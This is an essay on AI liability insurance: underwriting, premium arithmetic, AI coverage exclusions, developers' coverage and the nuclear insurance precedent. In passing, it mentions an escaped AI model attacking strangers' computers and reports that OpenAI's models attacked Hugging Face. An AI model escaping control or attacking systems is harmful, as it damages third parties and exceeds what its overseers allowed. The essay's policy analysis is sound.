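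There is better evidence that disclosure to regulators can improve safety. Courts kept GM's records about roof strength secret through a decade of lawsuits, until a Los Angeles judge released them in 2004 because plaintiffs wanted to share them with regulators. The government strengthened its roof standard in 2009, although other pressures contributed. In 2016, NHTSA recommended that protective orders and settlements let parties send it safety information. A similar exception would be easy to add in AI cases, and would let a regulator see a warning without making a child's chats public. The United States has no federal agency with comparable authority over frontier AI, so for now state attorneys general might be the best recipients.

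Governments can also insist on openness when they settle their own cases. Other companies can see from the Meta settlement's public terms which protections the states now expect. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with tobacco companies went further and required them to make millions of pages of internal documents public. Researchers have used these records for decades to study how the industry misled smokers, though most of the harm the records describe had happened before they were released.

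Incident reporting does not depend on anyone suing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, so most chatbot injuries would not qualify. The public also cannot request the reports. Reporting can fail too, as it did in the car industry. After a scandal over defective Firestone tires, a 2000 law led regulators to require carmakers to report death and injury claims. NHTSA received reports about crashes involving GM's ignition switch but did not recognize the defect, while the documents that explained it stayed secret in the Melton case. GM later paid a $35 million penalty for reporting the defect too late.

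Federal judges could start by following the existing rules on sealing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reports that only 11 federal districts have local civil rules that include their appeals court's sealing requirements. *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-24* (Engstrom, 2026) proposes a uniform national standard. Reuters' *The quiet consensus fueling US court secrecy* (2026) reports that the Stanford researchers also want courts to pay the legal fees of outsiders who successfully oppose secrecy, and that their center is hiring a lawyer to bring such challenges. It is too early to know whether these efforts will work. Even a strict rule on sealing would not open arbitration hearings, or discovery documents that neither side files with the court.

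## How underwriting can change what a company does

A developer may be able to keep its internal records out of court, but an insurer can ask for the same facts before selling it a policy. If the answers are bad, the insurer can charge more, demand changes or refuse coverage. Liability insurers also pay most of the money that injured people receive, as much as 90 percent by some estimates Trout cites, so they have a strong interest in how a company behaves. Underwriting could therefore put pressure on a developer every year, before anyone gets hurt.

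### The insurer's yearly loop

Suppose a frontier developer wants coverage for harm that its AI agents do to other people.

1. The developer fills in an application describing its products, revenue, safety practices and past incidents. If it misrepresents something important, the insurer can later cancel the policy and refuse to pay. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in an article that the Cato Institute published in condensed form, explain that this threat saves insurers a lot of checking, because they need to examine closely only the applications of customers who make a claim.
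2. Underwriters assess the risk. They may verify the answers, as environmental insurers do by surveying sites, and compare the developer with similar companies using claims data that insurers pool.
3. They set a price, which depends on the claims they expect, the insurer's costs and how unsure they are.
4. They set a deductible and a limit, which leave the developer some reason of its own to be careful. They can also exclude a risk altogether, as many insurers are now doing with AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).
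5. The insurer may attach conditions, such as a requirement that employees log in with multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password.
6. It may monitor the company during the year. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, has engineers on its staff, inspects the plants and adjusts each premium for what the inspectors find.
7. When someone makes a claim, adjusters investigate it. The insurer pays, or refuses if the developer broke the terms of the policy.
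8. At renewal, the insurer uses what it has learned to set a new price and new conditions, or declines to continue.

A yearly policy would come up for renewal twice before a typical federal civil case reached trial. The insurer can raise the premium without waiting for a verdict, because someone has sued a competitor or a new model did badly in a test. But at Anthropic's recent pace, a developer would release about four models during one policy, so an insurer that reviewed models only at renewal would set a premium that covered models it had never examined.

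The loop also depends on the courts, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If courts decided that developers are never liable for what criminals do with their models, insurers would expect to pay almost nothing for misuse and would have no reason to offer a discount for preventing it. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned a California working group on frontier models that insurance would probably not work without liability. Trout writes that the law also has to be fairly stable, because otherwise insurers can't price coverage with confidence or tell which safety measures are worth paying for.

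If claims arrive very long after the conduct that caused them, higher premiums come too late to change that conduct. People breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, for example, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later. An AI harm that took 20 years to appear would cause the same problem.

### A worked premium

A simple premium has three parts:

premium = expected claims + charge for uncertainty + expenses and profit

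Suppose the developer's agents have a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that costs it $110 million in damages. The policy has a $10 million deductible and a $100 million limit, so the insurer would pay $100 million, and its expected claims are $1 million a year. The underwriters are unsure of the 1 percent and need capital in reserve for a bad year, so they add $600,000. Expenses and profit add $400,000. The premium is then $2 million, or 2 percent of the limit, which is realistic. Trout reports that insurance for technology companies' professional errors typically costs 0.3 to 3 percent of the limit, and that insurers usually aim to spend 40 to 60 percent of premiums on claims.

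Now the developer adds a safeguard that halves the chance of an accident. The table is based on the assumption that the charge for uncertainty falls in proportion to expected claims.

| | Before the safeguard | After, if the insurer is convinced | After, if the insurer cannot verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims used in the price | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Charge for uncertainty | $600,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
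| Expenses and profit | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Premium | $2,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,000,000 |

Suppose the safeguard costs $400,000 a year. Whether it pays for itself depends on the insurance and on what the managers believe.

| Situation | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $550,000 | Yes |
| Insurance, and the premium falls | $850,000 | Yes |
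| Insurance, and the premium stays the same | $50,000 | No |
| No insurance, and managers think an accident is half as likely as it is | $275,000 | No |
| Insurance, the premium falls, and managers make the same mistake | $825,000 | Yes |

If its premium doesn't change, an insured company gains only the $50,000 it expects to save on the deductible from the safeguard. It therefore doesn't buy a safeguard that it would have bought without insurance, which is an example of moral hazard. But overconfident managers make better decisions about safeguards when they are insured, because a bill from an insurer is much harder to ignore than an accident they don't expect.

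For new risks, most of the premium may be a charge for uncertainty. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, at 6 to 10 percent of the limit. If the policy in the example cost $8 million and expected claims were still $1 million, the charge for uncertainty would be $6.6 million. Halving expected claims without reducing the uncertainty would save only $500,000, while evidence that cut the uncertainty charge by a quarter would save $1.65 million. A developer could therefore save more by letting the insurer examine its models than by making them safer, although the examination might reveal something worth fixing.

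Premiums also have little influence on a very rich company. Going by Mowshowitz's revenue figure, Anthropic takes in $2 million about every 16 minutes. Even $2 billion of coverage, at an annual premium of 10 percent of the limit, would cost it only a little more than one day's revenue. An insurer that wanted to change when such a company releases a model would probably have to set conditions on coverage or threaten to refuse it.

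### Do insurers act as private regulators?

*On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) describes an ideal outcome in which injurers and victims are both protected from financial risk and injurers still take the precautions they should. Scholars disagree about how close real insurers come to this ideal.

Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) is optimistic, arguing that insurers already do much of the work of safety regulators and sometimes do it better. A court learns only what the two sides choose to present, and a government agency may inspect only a small sample of what it oversees. An insurer has data from many policyholders and loses money if it misjudges them. It can also gain from safety, because once a customer has paid the premium, every accident avoided saves the insurer money. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require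 it, lower its premiums and win customers from competitors.

Some precautions also benefit people who did not pay for them, and insurers can take that into account. Car insurers often gave a 20 percent discount to drivers who installed LoJack, a transmitter that helps recover a stolen car. LoJack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, a benefit that an insurer covering many cars would consider but a driver deciding alone would ignore. Car insurers also paid for crash tests and lobbied for mandatory airbags. AI safety research similarly benefits a developer's competitors, so an insurer that covered several frontier developers might fund more of it than any of them would alone.

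Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, call this view the "regulation thesis" and think it is far too optimistic. An insurer that demands precautions may only be offsetting the moral hazard its own policy created. To count as a regulator, the insurer would have to make the company safer than it would have been without insurance. In the worked example, a discount for the safeguard meets that standard only if the managers underestimate the risk, because a well-informed uninsured company would have bought the safeguard anyway.

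Abraham and Schwarcz, as Trout recounts, also point out that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. If one insurer pays to make its customers safer, a competitor that didn't pay can offer them a lower premium. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, add that insurers as a group need risk to stay in business, so in the long run they may not want it to fall. This worry seems remote for frontier AI, because insurers have little business there to protect so far and a catastrophe could ruin several of them.

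The research Trout collected gives mixed evidence on whether insurers make their customers behave better. In one American study, drivers who let their insurers monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30 percent safer once monitored. But insurers that cover company directors often fail to take steps that could limit misconduct, and those that cover employers against discrimination claims mostly coach them to avoid lawsuits rather than to treat workers fairly.

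### When insurance reduces harm

Trout offers a model to explain why the results differ. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would benefit if developers bought more coverage, but it did not fund the research.

The model begins with how careful a company would be without insurance. If the company would already take the right amount of care, no insurer could improve on it, but competition, overconfidence or limited assets may make a company less careful than it should be. Insurance reduces care further through moral hazard, while the insurer's discounts, conditions and inspections increase it. Insurance reduces harm only when these measures increase care by more than moral hazard reduces it. Trout does not estimate the size of either effect, so the model can identify promising cases but cannot predict how many accidents insurance would prevent.

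Trout finds that precautions have the most room to improve for catastrophic accidents that injure strangers. Customers can stop buying an unsafe product, which gives its maker a reason to improve it even without liability, but people whose computers are attacked by an escaped AI model have no such influence. Frontier developers also have reasons to take too little care: they are racing for market share, competitors benefit from any safety research they publish, and young companies tend to neglect rare disasters.

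How much of this potential an insurer can realize depends on four things.

| | Insurance is more likely to reduce harm | Insurance is less likely to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | A few large companies, which an insurer can afford to inspect | Many consumers or small businesses |
| Risk | Large accidents that the insurer has knowingly covered | Crimes, harms that take decades to appear, and rapidly changing technology |
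| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual, which its policyholders own | A general insurer, or a subsidiary that insures only its parent company |
| Market | One or a few insurers, which keep most of the benefit of their safety work | Many insurers cutting prices to win customers |

Research on pollution fits the model fairly well. Insurance against large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have made companies more careful. Insurance against small, frequent pollution helped little at best and sometimes made matters worse.

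Some features of frontier AI make it easier for insurers to reduce risk, and others make it harder. There are only a few developers, and their worst accidents could be enormous, but the technology changes quickly and criminals can misuse it. Trout expects that, without government intervention, insurers would sell small policies that exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves. Trout therefore wants governments to require coverage for certain catastrophic risks.

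A single specialist insurer that covered every frontier developer could also have an incentive, under negligence law, to keep the industry's standards low. Juries often judge a company by what others in its industry do, so low standards could keep the insurer's claims down. The insurer would want the most careless developer to catch up with the others, but it might oppose research showing that all of them were careless. Trout thinks strict liability would largely remove this incentive, because the insurer would have to pay for accidents even when developers had followed common practice.

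Insurers' strictness also varies over time. In a soft market, insurers cut prices to compete for customers and have less reason to insist on precautions. After heavy losses, the market hardens, coverage becomes scarce and expensive, and insurers can demand more precautions. Insurers are therefore likely to be strictest just after a wave of accidents, so underwriting is less useful as an early control than its yearly schedule suggests.

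### What cyber insurance achieved

The closest test so far is insurance against cyberattacks, which, like AI, are a digital risk that changes quickly. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand this market. It hoped that insurers would learn which defenses worked and reward companies for adopting them, much as fire insurers reward companies for installing sprinklers. Insurers could also revise their policies every year, far faster than the government could write rules.

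The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that it did little for security. Insurers mostly helped companies pay for attacks and avoid liability for them. One reason was that insurers lacked data. Laws such as California's 2002 law made companies report thefts of personal information, but companies could keep most other attacks secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020, insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that insurers then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

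Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They used long questionnaires to find out whether a company had encryption or multi-factor authentication, but the answers did not show how well it used them. A company could truthfully answer yes and still have left some old accounts unprotected. Inspections would have revealed more, but customers and brokers disliked them, and an insurer that insisted could lose business. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Like the insured developer whose premium stays the same in the worked example, their customers had little financial reason to improve their security.

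Lawyers made the lack of information worse. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. After a cyberattack, lawyers often take charge of the investigation so that they can claim attorney-client privilege for its findings. Many tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and some ask them not to write a final report. Insurers almost never receive the findings in writing. One broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them copy or photograph them. An underwriter who had rebuilt a ransomware model after the losses of 2020 said that it came "from my understanding and not from real data."

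Insurers mostly accepted this because they also pay when customers lose lawsuits, and a frank report might help a plaintiff win. Liability gave them a reason to forgo information they needed to prevent future attacks. Some have begun to resist. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the investigators' report, and another insurer has drafted a policy that requires customers to hand over such reports.

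In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have since learned from their mistakes. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires. They also agree on certain defenses to require, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

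This is plausible, and a common minimum requirement can help even if the premium doesn't reflect anything a company does beyond it. But neither Trout nor Riedenstein gives figures for how many attacks the requirement prevented, or how many companies would have adopted multi-factor authentication anyway after seeing ransomware harm others. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers require it, but say insurers still struggle to check that customers maintain it properly.

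Trout has better evidence that insurers price cyber risk well overall. Two major attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers spent only 32.4 percent of that year's premiums on claims. Trout attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when millions of people began working from home on poorly protected systems. Schwarcz and Wolff see the ransomware surge as proof of how little insurers understood. On either reading, profits show only that premiums covered claims, which can happen without customers becoming any safer. Insurers had also limited their claims by excluding many catastrophes.

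Trout argues that even crude premiums would help with AI. For example, if the premium rose with the number of users, a developer would have a reason to expand more slowly, even if the insurer couldn't judge how careful the developer was. This could restrain a small company, but it would hardly affect a frontier developer whose premium amounts to a day's revenue.

### Would AI be easier to underwrite?

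Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers than cybersecurity. Few insurers employ people who can assess a frontier model, and experts do not agree on which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that governments require companies to report AI incidents now, instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, two decades after California's law on stolen personal data. Trout also supports transparency requirements, so the two sides disagree more about how much insurers could then achieve than about what governments should do.

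Insurers can sometimes estimate a risk well without a long record of past claims. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers had very little data but estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. Trout notes that this was roughly right, while the government's latest estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. Trout adds that AI should be easier to study in one respect, because experts can deliberately make a model fail at little cost, which nobody would try with a working reactor. But an insurer would have to repeat its tests for every new model, whereas a reactor's design stays much the same for decades.

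An insurer would also need the developer's permission to test unreleased models. Business customers may require a developer to carry some insurance, but that gives insurers less influence over catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies mostly exclude. A developer with more than $100 billion in cash can go without extra coverage for those risks if it doesn't want the testing.

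## What insurers are doing about AI risk

Many large insurers have been getting permission to stop covering AI models, rather than testing them. Most current general liability policies, which businesses buy mainly to cover injuries and property damage, don't mention AI. They therefore tend to cover harm involving AI, although the insurer never charged for it. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

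### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. In July 2025 it published optional forms, with a January 2026 edition date, that let insurers exclude generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote its own, broader exclusion. The table draws on descriptions in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) and Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

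| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," such as defamation |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional, and fiduciary liability | Claims over almost any use or development of AI |

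A gym's chatbot might give a customer dangerous advice about fasting that puts the customer in the hospital. CG 40 47 would exclude the claim from the gym's coverage, but CG 40 48 would not, because the customer suffered a bodily injury.

Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence." It also excludes claims about a company's AI policies and about its failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A retailer with this exclusion would still have coverage for most of its business, but a frontier developer would have very little left, since developing AI is most of what it does.

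### When a claim "arises out of" AI

The ISO forms exclude injuries "arising out of" generative AI, and insurers and their customers will probably disagree about what that means. Suppose a contractor asks a chatbot how much steel a balcony needs, and the balcony later collapses. The insurer blames the chatbot's estimate and refuses to pay, while the contractor blames a bad weld. American courts often interpret "arising out of" to require only a loose causal connection, which helps the insurer, but they also tend to resolve unclear exclusions against the insurer.

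ISO's definition of generative AI is also open to dispute. It includes any machine-learning system or model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses." Lyons describes a miscalibrated vision system that lets a whole production run of defective parts through. Most engineers wouldn't call that system generative, but an insurer could argue that its "pass" result is a response.

The word "alleged" in Berkley's exclusion could matter even more. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out that the insurer could invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff merely asserted that AI was involved. Plaintiffs usually want the defendant to be insured, so their lawyers may leave AI out of the complaint when they can. Other companies would then learn less about how AI contributed to the injury.

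Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that no leading case yet showed how courts would interpret the exclusions. She expects the first disputes to be over professional and directors' policies.

### How many exclusions regulators have approved

American insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators. CSIS reports that regulators approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI from coverage. The figure comes from The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*, published on April 23, 2026. CSIS sometimes gives it as the approval rate for insurers in general, but its fuller account says the requests came from subsidiaries of large insurers. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers,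 and says Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

The 80 percent figure is a share of requests, so it does not show how many policies now exclude AI. Approval only lets an insurer use the wording. AIG, for example, obtained that option but said it had no current plans to use it. Approval is also weak evidence that regulators think the exclusions are wise, because regulators are mainly concerned with insurers' solvency and consumer protection and generally don't tell insurers which risks to cover.

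Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports a later, larger and more detailed count. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 (58 percent) were already in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. An insurer that filed the same form in 40 states could account for 40 records, so the number of insurers is much smaller. CSIS puts it at more than 60 in 2026. The Trades Coverage count leaves out most insurers in the "non-admitted" market, which sell unusual coverage and can generally change their policy wording without state approval.

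Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Some may not adopt them, because a policy that excludes AI is harder to sell to a business that uses AI every day.

CSIS also reproduces an October 2025 chart from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations, or 80 percent, as excluded. Many of these exclusions exist because different policies cover different risks, not because insurers are retreating from AI. For example, employment practices insurance covers a biased hiring decision and product liability insurance doesn't, whether or not AI made the decision. The chart listed bodily injury and property damage from AI defects as still covered under general liability, which is the coverage that CG 40 47 removes.

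### Businesses that use AI and companies that develop it

Nearly all of this evidence concerns businesses that use AI rather than develop it. Of the 4,078 records, 3,955 involved types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly carry. The records show that a plumber may lose coverage for a chatbot's mistake, but not whether a developer such as OpenAI can insure itself against a lawsuit.

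Insurers can differ on whether to cover companies that build AI or those that use it. In October 2024, AXA XL added generative AI coverage to its cyber policy for companies that build or deploy their own models, but not for those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Underwriters can more easily check how a company tests its own model than how it uses someone else's. According to Big I, the specialist AI insurer Testudo planned before its launch to cover businesses that use AI but not developers, reasoning that developers already had ordinary technology insurance.

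OpenAI's standard business terms limit what a customer can recover to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic and other developers have comparable terms. If a clinic pays OpenAI $60,000 a year for a model whose advice leads to a $2 million malpractice judgment against the clinic, it can recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. If the clinic's insurer also excludes AI-related claims, the clinic must pay at least $1.94 million itself.

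### What insurance the developers have

OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks in October 2025, people familiar with the policy told the *Financial Times*. That limit is a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's policy, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for frontier developers, meaning that insurers were not willing to put enough money at risk.

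Anthropic warned in the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026 that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also said, in EconoTimes' paraphrase, that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or the expertise to cover a severe incident. More investment in insurance would ease a lack of capacity but not a lack of expertise. Warnings in a prospectus are partly a legal precaution, but this one is consistent with Aon's account of the market.

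Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports three more disclosures.

- Insurance did not pay the whole $1.5 billion settlement. CSIS says Anthropic agreed to pay it from its own balance sheet, so insurers may have paid a small part or nothing.
- Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a limit.
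- Its directors' and officers' insurance is becoming more expensive. This is weak evidence about AI risk, because any company that goes public gives its directors more shareholders who could sue them.

The indemnities may be the most important of the three. CSIS notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers from intellectual property claims, and that the liability limits in their contracts don't apply to those claims. If 1,000 customers each lost $5 million because a model had copied protected work, an uncapped promise would cost its developer $5 billion. The standard limit would still apply to most other harms, including wrongful death and cyberattacks.

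The risk of many losses at once is also the main reason insurers offer so little coverage. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million AI claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and almost never more than 130, so $130 million is nearly always enough to pay them. If instead all the businesses use the same model, and the 1 percent is the yearly chance that a flaw in it injures customers of every business, expected claims are still $100 million a year, but in a bad year the insurer owes $10 billion. Kalinich told the *Financial Times* that insurers could not afford a developer's mistake that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

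The size of a single claim is also hard to predict. False AI content cost Air Canada C$812 in the chatbot case, while the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who impersonated its executives with a deepfake.

### Self-insurance

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored setting up captives, which are insurance companies owned by the businesses they insure. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. The parent company funds the captive and pays it premiums, and the captive pays claims. This ensures that some money is available after an accident, and it can save tax, but the money still comes from the group. If OpenAI put $500 million into a captive and then lost a $2 billion lawsuit, its own money would pay the full $2 billion, including the $500 million from the captive.

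A captive is also a poor substitute for an outside underwriter, because its managers ultimately answer to the executives whose decisions they would have to question. Buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, could add some independent scrutiny, since a reinsurer would want to know what it was covering. But the captive would then face the shortage of capacity again.

### Specialist policies

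Several insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The table, based mostly on CSIS's descriptions, shows how some of these insurers decide what they cover.

| Insurer | What it covers | What it checks or measures |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than an agreed standard | The model's accuracy or error rate |
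| Armilla | Underperformance, false output and regulatory violations, up to $25 million | The system's quality and risks, before it offers coverage |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer | AI agents, up to $50 million | Compliance with its own standard, AIUC-1 |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over businesses' use of generative AI | Exposure to AI lawsuits, without lengthy audits |

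Munich Re's policy for a mortgage-screening tool is the clearest example of insurance that depends on a measurement. The insurer evaluated the tool itself. If the agreed error rate for such a tool were 2 percent and the actual rate rose to 3 percent, the policy would pay. This gives the tool's maker a reason to measure its errors before selling it. The method works for a narrow task with right and wrong answers, but nobody can set a similar target for everything a general-purpose model might do.

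AIUC-1 is a broader standard. Outside auditors check a company's AI agents against requirements on security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. The insurer can then make coverage depend on the result. AIUC's named customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. The standard focuses on agents that businesses sell or use, so it would do less about an accident during a developer's own training or internal testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

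A frontier developer also has little financial reason to accept an audit for this coverage, since a $50 million policy would have paid about 3 percent of Anthropic's copyright settlement. A certificate might still reassure the developer's customers. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate frontier models because releases were restricted and benchmarks were outdated, so they had to "price uncertainty rather than risk."

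Specialist AI policies do not yet replace the coverage that AI exclusions remove. Trades Coverage found no standalone AI policy for contractors from insurers in the regulated "admitted" market. ISO confirmed on July 10 that it was drafting an exclusion for agentic AI, 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Even without that exclusion, some existing cyber policies may not cover that kind of attack if they define a "user" as an employee or contractor.

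### Does withdrawal make anyone more careful?

CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States, and worries that AI adoption will slow if insurers withdraw coverage. Exclusions can discourage some uses. Suppose AI saves a business $100,000 a year but brings a 1 percent annual chance of a $5 million claim, an expected loss of $50,000 a year. If its insurance policy doesn't mention AI, the business can mostly ignore that loss. If the policy excludes AI, the business still comes out ahead by using AI. But a business that faces the same risk and saves only $30,000 a year would do better to stop.

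Exclusions can also make customers care more about safety by removing moral hazard. The first business would now pay up to $25,000 a year more for a model that halved the chance of a claim, which gives developers some reason to offer one. But the business would have to know which model was safer, and if it had only $500,000 to lose, it would pay at most $2,500 a year more for that model.

There is little sign so far that exclusions are slowing the adoption of AI. Rosanes cites a survey in which 38 percent of contractors said AI had a measurable effect on their business in 2026, up from 17 percent in 2025, while insurers were filing thousands of exclusions on the policies contractors buy. But it is early, and many businesses have not yet renewed their insurance or had a claim refused. Some may not know that their policy has changed.

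Exclusions are a poor control on conduct because a business that tests its chatbot for months loses the same coverage as one that installs it without testing. They neither reward precautions nor specify any. An insurer that required testing as a condition of coverage would at least specify one. Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that, without them, underwriters might refuse to insure some businesses at all. That is a good reason to let insurers use them, but it doesn't make the excluded activity safer.

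The effect on frontier developers is different because most of their exposure was never insured. If OpenAI lost a $2 billion case, a $300 million policy would leave it to pay $1.7 billion. This gives it more reason to be careful than full coverage would, up to the limit of what it can pay. But no insurer stands to lose the $1.7 billion, so none has that reason to inspect OpenAI's models, and accident victims can collect that amount only from OpenAI.

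CSIS's best example of insurance as a control comes from shipping. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply. The sanctions worked because nearly all major oil ports refuse ships without this insurance. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, don't have to show anyone proof of insurance before they train or release a model.

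## Compulsory insurance and public backstops for catastrophic losses

A legislature could require developers to prove they can pay for catastrophic losses. Without such a rule, a developer has little reason to insure against a loss larger than everything it owns, because bankruptcy already limits what it can lose. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, therefore expects the market to leave the largest catastrophes uncovered.

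Suppose a young AI company with $1 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $5 billion accident, and would pay the damages five years later. Without insurance, it can lose only its $1 billion in assets, so its expected loss is $10 million a year, worth about $6 million today at a 10 percent discount rate. If the law requires it to carry $5 billion of cover, the insurer has to charge roughly $50 million a year up front for expected claims alone. A safeguard that halves the risk would then save the company $25 million a year instead of about $3 million, provided the insurer can verify that the safeguard works.

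### How nuclear insurance works

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. At first, American utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers were unwilling to sell. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor owners to carry insurance and caps their liability to the public after an accident. The table combines figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

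| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The site's private insurers | $500 million |
| Secondary | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million more per reactor | About $0.75 billion |
| Losses above roughly $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

After a $5 billion accident, for example, the site's insurers would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors would pay the other $4.5 billion, about $47 million per reactor. Nobody collects this money in advance, and an owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the $4.5 billion would take two years. Collecting the whole secondary layer would take nearly seven.

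The law concentrates liability on the reactor's owner. If a supplier's faulty valve causes a meltdown, the owner's insurance pays the victims. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also has to give up most of its legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove that the owner was careless. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, which lets insurers put all the money they are willing to risk into one policy per site. But concentrating liability on the owner gives suppliers less reason to check their parts, because they don't have to pay for the damage.

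Insurers sell the primary layer through a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers. According to the pool, its policy has a lifetime limit of $500 million per site. The average site paid about $1.5 million for this cover in 2025, or 0.3 percent of the limit.

The pool's inspectors rate each plant, and Trout reports that their ratings correlate with the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's findings and with an industry safety index that is usually private. The inspectors can therefore tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, though the correlation does not show that adjusting the premiums made any plant safer.

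A mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants themselves. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the federal regulator worried that an owner might not be able to afford the cleanup, and it now requires at least $1.06 billion of this cover at each site. Trout partly credits nuclear insurers for a fall of more than 90 percent in serious safety incidents. They probably helped, but the regulator also licenses and inspects the plants, and nobody has separated the two effects.

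### The record, and the argument about subsidy

The Three Mile Island accident, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania, produced more claims than any other under the Act. The insurance pools advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and paid lost wages to more than 600 people and families. This money came far sooner than a lawsuit would have provided it, although the last litigation did not end until 2003. Claims and legal costs totaled about $71 million.

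No American accident has exceeded the primary layer, so the secondary layer has never been used. Nobody knows whether the owners of 95 reactors would all pay promptly after a disaster that might also shut down their own plants.

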